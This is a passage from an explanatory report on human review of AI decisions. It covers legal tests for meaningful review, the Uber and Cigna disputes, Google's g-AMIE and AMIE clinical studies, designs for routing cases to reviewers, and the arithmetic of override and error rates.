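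Human review does not help if the reviewers apply the wrong threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user in Canada whose conversations its systems had flagged for violence. Staff considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet the company's standard of an imminent and credible risk. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later said it would have referred the account to the police under its revised criteria. The reviewers had months, so a faster process would not have changed the outcome. A lower threshold might have, but it would also have sent police to the homes of other users who never intended to hurt anyone.

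Such false alarms can do serious harm. In 2025 Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press investigated software that scans pupils' accounts for signs of danger. In Lawrence, Kansas, it produced more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be of no concern. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in a school chat, and she spent the night in jail.

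A simplified example shows how human review can reduce false alarms but also block or delay genuine alerts. Suppose a service has a million teenage users, of whom 1,000 are in acute danger. Its software detects 900 of them but also flags 1% of the others, or 9,990 teenagers, so only about one alert in 12 is genuine. Now suppose reviewers dismiss nine in ten of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the genuine alerts. They pass on 855 genuine alerts and 999 false ones, so nearly half are genuine, but they block alerts about 45 teenagers in danger. The review also delays alerts about others.

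Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on who receives the alert. If missing a teenager in danger is 50 times as bad as worrying a parent needlessly, an alert is justified whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. That chance is 8% for unreviewed alerts, so the service should contact parents without waiting for a reviewer. But if a mistaken police visit is so harmful that missing a real danger is only four times as bad, the chance must exceed 20%, and only the reviewed alerts meet that threshold.

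These weights would differ between families. A teenager who has told a chatbot about a violent father could be in more danger after a message home. Review also intrudes on privacy, because in this example strangers would read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 teenagers who were in no acute danger. A service could reduce both problems by sending parents a brief alert immediately when the danger seems extreme, and having a person review less urgent cases before parents are alerted.

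### Which decisions suit approval

These cases suggest that human approval suits decisions that are slow, separable and hard to reverse. A decision is slow enough if waiting for a reviewer does less harm than the errors she would prevent. It is separable if she can judge it without following everything the system did before and will do next. If a decision is easy to undo, checking it afterwards usually takes less effort.

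| Decision | Can it wait? | Can a person judge it separately? | Can someone undo it? | Suitable human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a face match | Usually, for minutes | Yes | Only in part, after an arrest | Approval, by two people where Article 14 requires it |
| Adjusting pressure in a gas network | Rarely | No, each change affects the next | Usually | Monitoring, with the power to stop the system |
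| Braking for a pedestrian | No | No | No | Testing beforehand |
| Showing a crisis line | No | Yes | Yes | Checks on the system as a whole |
| Alerting a parent | Depends on the danger | Yes | No | Approval, except where delay is too dangerous |
| Calling the police about a threat | Often, for a short time | Yes | No | Approval |
| Allowing driverless cars on freeways | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not harm already done | Approval by a regulator |

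Braking in a self-driving car is the hardest case, because a mistake can kill someone and no reviewer could act in time. But a person can decide beforehand where the car may drive. If the cars repeatedly misread construction zones, the regulator can keep them off freeways. Utah's officials can similarly keep an AI prescribing service at the stage where physicians approve every renewal.

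## What counts as real review?

A reviewer can sign off on an output without considering it. European data protection authorities defined early on what a reviewer must do, because a company could otherwise avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by putting a person in the process. Utah officials have now drafted a similar definition for medicine, and drivers and patients have gone to court over human checks they considered meaningless.

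### The European and British test

The EU's data protection authorities set the basic test in guidelines that they last revised in February 2018. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, added in 2019 that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it, according to an ICO blog post.

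The ICO's current draft guidance is more detailed. Under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
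- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should review every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer took part. The ICO consulted on the draft guidance until 29 May 2026, as Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* notes, and it plans to use the guidance as a basis for a statutory code.

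British law is much less demanding of the intelligence services than of ordinary companies, which need a person who actually takes part in the decision. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an intelligence service's decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. A reject button would be enough to avoid that classification, even if nobody ever pressed it.

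Many human sign-offs fall short of real review. *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's findings on automated recruitment, reports that most employers believed their software only supported decisions that people made. One case study describes a tool that marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but he reads the green applications carefully and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one. The same reviewer can therefore review some applicants properly but not others, and is least likely to do so for the people who most need a second look.

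### Utah's draft definition

On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance". The office prepared it with state representative Dave Shallenberger for the legislature's 2027 session. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office calls it "not set in stone", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

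The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what the system does before a clinician decides:

- An *assistive* system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but it takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision".
- A *directive* system follows a written protocol that has been approved, and acts first, so a provider can review the action only afterwards.
- An *integrated autonomous* system makes diagnoses, treats patients or issues prescriptions with no meaningful review at all.

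A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider has assessed "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it, and could have changed or rejected it. Five things do not count:

- reviewing only some of the outputs as a sample
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received
- making sure only that the software worked or that every field of a form is filled in
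- letting outputs take effect by default if no clinician objects
- a review by someone who cannot judge the output properly because her caseload is too heavy, her time too short or her information too thin

Approval before release is therefore the only one of the five forms of human oversight that could qualify. A veto, after-the-fact review and a sampling audit would all fail, however carefully the clinician worked. Doctronic's renewal service would count as assistive while physicians approve each prescription and have the time and information to do it properly. It would become autonomous once the company moved to random sampling.

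The last exclusion makes a system's class depend on the reviewer's workload. If a developer sells a program as assistive but a hospital gives one doctor too many of its outputs to judge, the program would be prescribing without meaningful review under the draft's wording. Directive and autonomous systems could operate in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, the kind of contract Doctronic has with the state, so the hospital could break the law by cutting staff. The class would also affect who is responsible for a patient's injury.

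### Uber's fraud reviewers

Courts and regulators have had to decide whether a human check was real. Uber used software that applied dozens of rules to detect driver fraud. The company told the Amsterdam District Court that a specialised team then investigated each case, and that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*.

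On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the cases of three of the four drivers. Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court found the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber's internal rules required staff to look at facts beyond the software's alert. But WageIndicator's *April 2023* explains that the company gave no examples of drivers its risk team in Kraków had contacted before making a final decision, and didn't say how many there were.

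The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court thought this made real human intervention plausible. Proper review doesn't always require an interview, since a careful employee might establish fraud from trip records alone. But an interview leaves evidence, and Uber had little else to show. For the other three drivers, the court found that Uber had not shown what its staff in Kraków contributed, not that nobody there had looked at the files.

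The court ruled the same day on a case against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. The case was mainly about access to information. Ola had to disclose the data and profiling behind its drivers' "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles", which fed into automated decisions about work and pay, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. Despite that headline, the ruling was about data, not employment status. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling against it and imposed €584,000 in penalty payments, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

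In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent removals and describes the fraud suspensions as usually brief (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*). Uber will appeal (The Next Web, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*), so the regulator's findings could still change.

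### The allegations against Cigna

The best-known American example is still an allegation. Cigna, a large health insurer, used a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to compare the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis code. If Cigna's coverage policy did not accept that diagnosis as a reason for the treatment, a company doctor could sign off a denial.

In a 2023 lawsuit that relied on a ProPublica investigation, patients allege that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) gives the other figures in the case as about 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, including 60,000 by a single doctor in one month. At 1.2 seconds each, 60,000 denials would take 20 hours. The patients also allege that doctors denied claims in batches. A doctor who spent a minute on a batch of 50 would average 1.2 seconds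 per claim without necessarily opening any of them.

The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) sets out both sides' arguments. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and argues that its doctors could work efficiently because the coverage policies had already settled which diagnoses justified which treatments. The patients answer that California law requires a licensed physician, not a computer, to decide whether care is medically necessary.

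Cigna has a point if the doctor's only task was to compare two codes, since a longer look would add little. But a clerk may have entered the wrong code, and the doctor could find that out only from the patient's notes. Cigna says its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". If that did not include the notes, the doctor could not have caught the mistake even in an hour. Cigna also says its doctors can reverse a denial if the patient supplies better information on appeal, but many people who are refused never appeal.

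No court has decided how long the doctors spent or whether their review was lawful. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' main claim because he found nothing in their health plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. He allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) to proceed. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he did so because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care.

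One of the three named plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides then proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the remaining two may represent other patients (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

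### A working checklist

These rules and disputes suggest six conditions for real review. The review has to take place before the output takes effect. The reviewer needs authority and competence (from the European guidelines), information (from the ICO's criteria) and time (from Utah's draft). There also has to be a record of the review, a condition drawn from the ICO's guidance and from Uber's failure to prove what its staff did.

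These texts offer weaker support for reviewer independence. It follows from the ICO's warning against routinely applying recommendations and from the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias. Utah's draft would also protect it indirectly, by barring hospitals from making the use of an AI tool a condition of employment or pay.

| Condition | What to ask | Warning sign |
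|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can she change or refuse this output herself? | A refusal needs a manager's consent |
| Competence | Does she know the field and how this software tends to fail? | She has never seen examples of its past errors |
| Information | Can she see the facts that would reveal a mistake? | Her screen shows only the software's summary |
| Time | Can she read those facts and think about them? | Her quota allows less time than the reading takes |
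| Independence | Does she form her own view, and can she disagree without a penalty? | Refusals count against her targets |
| Record | Could an outsider find out later what she saw and did? | The log contains only her name and "approved" |

A reviewer needs all six, because having one doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, an excellent cardiologist who hasn't been shown the blood test cannot notice that a patient's kidneys are failing, even with another ten minutes.

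### 400 outputs in eight hours

A clinician who must approve 400 AI-drafted prescription renewals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, or 63 if she takes an hour of breaks. At 240 words a minute, she can read about 290 words in 72 seconds, which leaves no time to think. An interview that covers Doctronic's eight topics could easily be longer than that. For a blood-pressure drug, she should also look at recent test results.

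If a proper check takes four minutes, she can do 120 a day, and the queue needs more than three clinicians. She may well have the authority and competence to refuse a renewal, but she doesn't have enough time to check each one properly. Under Utah's draft, her approvals would probably not count as meaningful review. Under the ICO's guidance, any significant decisions she approved without real consideration would count as solely automated, and the stricter rules on health data would apply to them.

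She may do better to divide her time unevenly. If 360 of the renewals are simple enough to check in 45 seconds each, she has just over five minutes for each of the other 40. This works only if something reliably separates the simple cases from the difficult ones. If the same software does the sorting, a dangerous renewal that it wrongly labels as simple will get the 45-second check.

Her independence may also suffer, because approving a renewal takes one click, while refusing it may require a written reason and a call to the patient. If each refusal takes an extra four minutes, 20 refusals take 80 minutes and leave her 60 seconds per case instead of 72. Each error she finds leaves her less time to look for others and makes her go home later. An employer could remove this pressure by passing refused cases to a colleague or by lowering the day's quota when refusals rise.

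For other outputs, 72 seconds may be plenty. A steward comparing two clear photographs of a face might need only ten seconds. A company therefore has to measure how long a careful reviewer takes on its own cases when working without a quota, and base reviewers' workload on that time.

### What logs can prove

Logs can disprove review more easily than they can prove it. A clinician who never opened the blood test did not use it, but one who kept it open for 70 seconds may have studied it or been doing something else. The pattern over many cases is more informative. For example, a clinician could average 72 seconds per case by closing half of the cases within five seconds and leaving a few open over lunch. A rule that every case must stay open for a minute would raise the recorded times but would not make clinicians read the cases.

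A useful log keeps the AI's original output, the software version, what the reviewer saw on screen, her changes and her reasons. Reasons in her own words are better evidence than a menu choice, and the same sentence pasted into 300 files suggests that she did not consider them separately. For some cases, the company can also ask her to record her own decision before she sees the AI's, which gives direct evidence of whether she can decide without it. Uber might have fared better with a few dozen files that showed staff investigating an alert and clearing the driver.

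### What a low override rate means

Companies often report how many outputs their reviewers change or reject, but a very low rate can mean either that the system is good or that the reviewer isn't paying attention. The agreement rates that Doctronic sends to Utah are ambiguous in the same way. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO's position was that routine agreement is a reason to investigate, and that decisions may count as solely automated if the reviewers also cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the outputs.

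The override rate depends only on the share of outputs that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches (*c*), and the share of correct outputs that she overrides (*f*).

Override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A company that knows only the override rate can't work out the other three. It can estimate *c* by secretly adding test cases with known errors to the queue, and *f* by adding cases it knows are correct.

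Say the clinician reviews 8,000 renewals in a month and overrides 20 of them, all correctly. Her override rate of 0.25% doesn't show how many errors she missed, but the company can estimate that by also giving her 60 renewals with planted errors, about three a day. If she catches 54 of these, or 90%, the real queue probably contained about 22 errors, and she missed two. If she catches only six, it probably contained about 200, and 180 reached patients.

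Sixty tests give only a rough estimate of her catch rate. She caught six, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%, which would put the number of real errors between about 100 and 400. The estimate is still precise enough to tell an attentive reviewer from an inattentive one.

The method depends on how realistic the planted errors are. If the company plants a tenfold overdose while the software's real mistakes are missed blood tests, the clinician will look better at catching the software's mistakes than she is. Planted errors should resemble mistakes the software has made, including some that earlier reviewers missed. The reviewer should know that some cases are planted but not which ones, and the system must block every planted prescription from reaching a pharmacy, even if she approves it.

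## How are human-verified AI services built?

How a company builds its service largely determines whether a reviewer gets the facts, time and authority she needs. Most human-verified services have seven parts: intake, a draft output, the evidence the reviewer sees, routing, the reviewer's decision, release and an audit log.

### Seven parts and how they fail

Intake gathers the facts of the case, usually by interviewing the user, but patients often leave things out. Google Research's *SymptomAI* reports a study of 13,917 people using experimental symptom chatbots, conducted partly because earlier tests did not capture how incomplete everyday descriptions are. An interview also can't supply every fact. According to the pharmacy magazine Drug Topics (2026), Doctronic's software can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, as a pharmacist can.

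Intake software can turn a patient away before any clinician knows about the case. Under Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, if the software can't read a patient's pill bottle, the patient gets an email address for technical support rather than a referral to a physician.

The software then drafts an output, such as a prescription renewal or a message to the patient. The draft may be wrong or too long to check properly. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the draft to judge it. If she sees only the software's summary of an interview, she can't notice a symptom the summary omits.

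Routing determines which cases get human review and who reviews them. It fails when a dangerous case looks routine, or when a psychiatric question reaches a clinician who knows little psychiatry.

After the AI writes a draft, a human reviewer approves, edits or rejects it. *Editing with AI* (2025) compares three ways for doctors to answer patients' questions: writing from scratch, correcting an AI draft by hand, and telling the AI how to revise it. Doctors liked the drafts' polished language but often had to make them shorter, clearer and more conversational. Telling the AI what to change may save typing, but the new version can contain new mistakes, so the doctor has to read it again.

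A service should send an output only after the reviewer has approved it, and should send exactly the version she approved. Some services send replies before they are reviewed. The telehealth company Alan assigns a general practitioner to every conversation with its chatbot, Mo, and the doctor has 15 minutes to rate each reply, according to Vedadi and colleagues. The doctor can correct a reply or take over the conversation, but a patient could act on bad advice before then.

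The audit log records what each part did. Doctronic has promised Utah a log of every decision point in its system. After an injury, an investigator should be able to use such a log to work out whether the patient never mentioned a symptom, the draft omitted it, or the reviewer saw it and approved the renewal anyway. A company that keeps only the final prescription can't tell these failures apart, so it won't know which part to fix.

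### How g-AMIE works

Vedadi and colleagues built an experimental system, g-AMIE (guardrailed Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), that shows how these parts fit together. It leaves all individual advice to a physician and consists of three programs, or agents, that run on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model.

The dialogue agent conducts the interview by text. It takes the patient's history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what it has learned and asks the patient to correct any mistakes.

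The guardrail agent screens each message before the patient sees it. If it detects a diagnosis or a recommendation meant for that patient, it tries up to three times to rewrite the message. The researchers added this check because a chatbot trained to be helpful may answer when a worried patient presses it. When an actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis.

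The line between information and advice is not always clear. Three people who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations agreed on 80% of them.

After the interview, the note agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record with four sections: the patient's own account (subjective), measurable findings (objective), the assessment and the plan. It writes the two factual sections first and bases the diagnosis and plan on them, then drafts a message to the patient. The physician reviews everything in a "clinician cockpit", a screen the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. Because the interview is already over, she can do this whenever she has time.

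### How well g-AMIE performed

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in 60 simulated cases. Half of the conditions were ones that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently, and the rest were harder. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician from a control group of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with a clinician from a control group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. The clinicians also had to withhold individual advice and write a note and message for a supervisor.

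Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, acted as overseers. They did not know whether a person or g-AMIE had conducted the interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. A separate panel of physicians then rated the results, and an AI grader compared the diagnoses with the known answers.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
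|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overseer's edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Overall quality after oversight rated poor or worse | 20% | 35% | 25% |

Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study. Text consultations are slow because the physician has to type, so the saving over a phone call might be smaller. Overseers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because its notes were much longer. In interviews, they described reading and editing the notes as hard work.

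Overseers' edits reduced the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's notes more often than they improved it, contrary to the expectation that sign-off improves an output. Of the 60 cases, 4 got better, 13 got worse and 43 stayed the same. The independent raters also judged that overseers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

The overseers made some improvements that these figures don't measure. They consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, which appeared in g-AMIE's notes about as often as in the clinicians'. Their edits improved follow-up plans but tended to make the choice of tests worse. Part of the decline in diagnostic quality could be statistical, because a very good draft has more room to get worse. The overseers also had no training for the task, and several wanted to question the patient directly, which the cockpit did not allow.

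g-AMIE's lead over the clinicians is weaker evidence than it looks. Physicians are used to discussing diagnoses as they take a history, and the study made them stop. They also worked by text, without practice, in a format built around the AI. The patients were actors with scripted conditions, and all the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which funded the study. The results support g-AMIE as a way to prepare a case for a physician, but they don't show how it would perform in a busy clinic.

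### A trial with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a later version of AMIE on 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. The patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version gave them possible diagnoses, so a physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and spoke to the patient afterwards.

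None of the supervising physicians had to stop a conversation. They spoke up in three cases, once because AMIE had mistaken a past operation for a future one. AMIE listed the final diagnosis among its possibilities for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and ranked it first for 55. Raters who did not know who had written each treatment plan found AMIE's about as safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

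The study also had a problem getting AMIE's output to reviewers. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so staff had to store each transcript and email it. This did little harm because the clinician still examined the patient. In a service where a clinician had to approve AMIE's plan without an appointment, the same problem would make the patient wait or could lead the clinician to approve a case without reading it.

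Live supervision also takes a physician's time for the whole conversation, which removes the saving that g-AMIE offered. Because a physician was always watching, the trial can't show what would have happened without one. The clinic excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, and patients who had only a phone.

*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger trial, which Google has since launched. It compares Google's conversational AI with standard practice at Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Because the trial has a control group, it could provide much better evidence than the Boston study on whether patients do as well with the AI.

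### Four ways to route a case

g-AMIE sends every case to a physician. Other services save reviewers' time by sending them only some cases, or by leaving the choice to the user.

| Design | Example | What reaches the user without review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Curai Health | No care decision | Every case needs a clinician |
| Escalate by rule | Legion Health, after its early review phases | Renewals that trigger no rule | Dangers that the rules or the software miss |
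| Escalate by confidence | ASHABot | Answers with high confidence | Confident mistakes |
| Offer a paid check | Doctronic's general chatbot | Every answer in the chat | Users may not know when they need a doctor |

Curai Health, a US online clinic, uses AI to ask patients about their symptoms for about two minutes. A doctor or nurse practitioner then reads the full intake and decides on the care plan, according to Curai Health's *AI-powered primary care real clinicians*. The company promises a review within 60 minutes, and the clinician can ask for a chat or video visit if the case is complex. Keeping a clinician in charge is still the norm, and PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) places most commercial clinical AI products in the lowest two of four levels of autonomy, assistive and semi-autonomous.

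Legion Health's AI service in Utah renews psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants, for patients who already take them, and it uses set rules to escalate cases to a clinician. The Utah Department of Commerce lists the "hard stops" that trigger escalation: suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy, or a request for human review. Physicians still have to approve the first 250 requests. After that, the rules determine which patients see a clinician before a renewal is released.

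A regulator can easily inspect a list of rules and notice, for example, that a dangerous drug interaction is missing. But software still has to recognise when a rule applies. A patient who types "I want to kill myself" should trigger Legion's rule, while one who writes that her family would manage fine without her might not trigger it. A patient who fears losing her medicine may also hide her symptoms.

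A service can use the AI's confidence to decide which questions to send to people, without anyone having to list the dangers in advance. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India, who have only a few weeks of training. When the chatbot can't answer a question, it sends the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. Their answers also improve the chatbot's knowledge base, so it should need their help less often.

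Many systems could instead give each output a confidence score and send those below a threshold to a human reviewer. Suppose software drafts 1,000 renewals, 50 of them wrong, and scores each from 0 to 100. Assume for simplicity that the reviewer catches every error she sees.

| Confidence score | Renewals | Errors | Reviews per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 100 | 27 | About 4 |
| 80 to 94 | 200 | 16 | 12.5 |
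| 95 or above | 700 | 7 | 100 |

With a threshold of 80, the reviewer reads 100 renewals and 23 errors reach patients. Raising the threshold to 95 means she reads 300 and 7 errors reach patients. Catching one error takes an average of 12.5 reviews in the middle group and 100 in the top group. If the company considers preventing one error worth 50 reviews, it should therefore choose 95. If the errors are so dangerous that preventing one is worth 200 reviews, she should read every renewal.

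This works only if the software reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount during a conversation whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong. If errors were spread evenly across the scores in the example, the reviewer would find only about 15 of the 50 by reading the 300 renewals with the lowest scores. A company can detect this problem by also sending her a random sample of high-scoring cases. The company needs to repeat this check whenever it changes the model, since a score of 95 may no longer mean what it did.

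Doctronic's general chatbot, which is separate from its Utah renewal service, lets users decide whether to see a doctor. The chat is free, and a video visit with a doctor costs $39 without insurance, according to Doctronic's *Licensed Human Doctors Available 24/7*. Doctronic's *Resource Center* describes a service that begins with an "AI doctor" and connects the user to a physician "only if needed". The physician receives the AI's summary but conducts her own consultation, so she does not sign off the chatbot's answer before the user reads it. Users whom the chatbot has wrongly reassured may need a doctor most, but they have little reason to pay for one.

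A service can combine these designs, as Doctronic's renewal service does by using both fixed rules and a complexity threshold. An explicit rule, such as one for pregnancy, would still apply when the software was confident in the wrong dose.

### Screens that keep the reviewer thinking

Reviewers will probably check less evidence if they have to hunt for it. g-AMIE's cockpit shows the transcript, note and patient message side by side, so the overseer can verify a statement against the transcript, but she has to find the relevant passage herself. Linking each statement to the patient's own words would make this quicker.

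In one simulated case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. If the note had linked its reasoning to the patient's answers about pain, the overseer could have spotted the contradiction in seconds. Links can't reveal what the note leaves out, so the screen could also highlight symptoms that appear in the transcript but not in the note.

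Having the reviewer record her own decision before she opens the AI's draft may also stop the draft from steering what she looks for. g-AMIE's overseers saw the interview and the proposed diagnosis on the same screen, so the study can't show whether judging the case first would have improved their edits.

Having reviewers answer first and check an AI's sources does not fully prevent them from accepting its mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a test in which 46 physicians answered medical questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer. They also judged whether each source the AI cited supported its answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct answer about 35% of the time. They might have switched more often without the sources, but this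 comparison did not test that.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), physicians followed clinical guidelines 50.5% of the time on their own and 70.0% after reviewing an AI's recommendations. The AI's help raised the rating of the physician's plan in 51 of 200 scenarios and lowered it in 6. One physician adopted useful suggestions but rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test.

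These results look far better than those of g-AMIE's overseers, but this study tested whether AI could improve a physician's plan, while the g-AMIE study tested whether a physician could improve an AI's draft. Both results are what one would expect if the AI was better than the physicians at the task the researchers scored. Guideline scores also favour software, which can list every recommended test at once, while a physician often spreads tests over several visits.

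Asking for a first judgment takes time because the reviewer has to work through the case before she can use the draft. A service could reserve this step for risky drugs and a random share of other cases. For the remaining cases, the service could require her to answer one question that she can't answer without looking at the evidence. Before approving lisinopril, for example, she might have to enter the date and result of the patient's last potassium test. This adds a few seconds and makes a missing test hard to overlook.

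### The privacy cost of review

Each reviewer is one more person who reads the user's data. In the Boston trial, a supervising physician watched the patient's conversation, and a different clinician received the transcript. A hospital employee then removed identifying details, a researcher checked the result, and three physicians rated the conversation. As many as seven people could have read what a patient typed to a chatbot. An ordinary service would need fewer reviewers, but patients may still not expect anyone to read their messages. Patients rated AMIE favourably on most questions but were less sure that it would keep their information confidential.

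Some users choose a chatbot because it seems more private than a doctor. Doctronic lets people chat anonymously and discards the conversation when they close the browser. If they see one of its physicians, the company automatically shares the AI's summary with that physician. The summary helps the physician understand the case, but a user who told the software about a drug habit may not want a person to read about it.

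Redaction, the removal of identifying details, helps most when the reader does not need to know who the patient is. The Boston staff removed identifiers by hand before they sent transcripts to Google, following the US "Safe Harbor" standard, which lists details to remove such as names and exact dates. Doctronic also has to redact the sample cases in its monthly reports to Utah. Redaction is less useful for sign-off, because a physician who approves a prescription has to know she has the right patient's records and can't safely judge a dose without facts such as age and other medicines. Free text can also identify a patient after her name is removed, for instance if it mentions a rare disease and her job as the only vet in a small town.

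For the reviewer, limiting access is usually more practical. Under Doctronic's agreement, the AI must process only the minimum health information it needs, and only authorised staff may see patients' data. Access can also be limited within a single case. A physician renewing a blood-pressure drug needs the patient's kidney results but not the photograph of their identity card.

Privacy can conflict with the reviewer's need for information. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic's pilot should require access to each patient's existing health record. Full access would let a reviewer notice a missing test or an old allergy, but could also show her a psychiatric admission or an abortion that has nothing to do with the renewal. A narrower connection could fetch only the latest kidney results, potassium level and blood pressure. The reviewer would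 miss anything outside that list, so the company should let her request more and record her reason.

Access logs record who opened which file and when. They can deter a reviewer from opening a neighbour's file if somebody reads the logs. An audit log of the review is more sensitive because it may contain the interview, the draft and the reviewer's comments. Doctronic promises not to keep patient data longer than continuity of care and quality checks require. If a company deletes its audit logs too early, an injured patient may be unable to prove what the reviewer saw, but the longer the company keeps them, the more a hacker can steal. The company can reduce the risk of theft by storing the logs separately, encrypting them and linking to the relevant version of the medical record instead of copying it.

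## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Reviewers catch some AI errors, miss many others, and now and then spoil an output that was right.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer checks all of them, corrects a share *d* of the errors, and wrongly changes a share *f* of the outputs that were correct. After her review, the error rate is:

Final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

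The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors she adds. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs when a reviewer catches half of all errors (*d* = 50%) and introduces errors into 1% of correct outputs (*f* = 1%).

| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
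| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 | 5.9% |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 | 1.98% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 | 1.49% |

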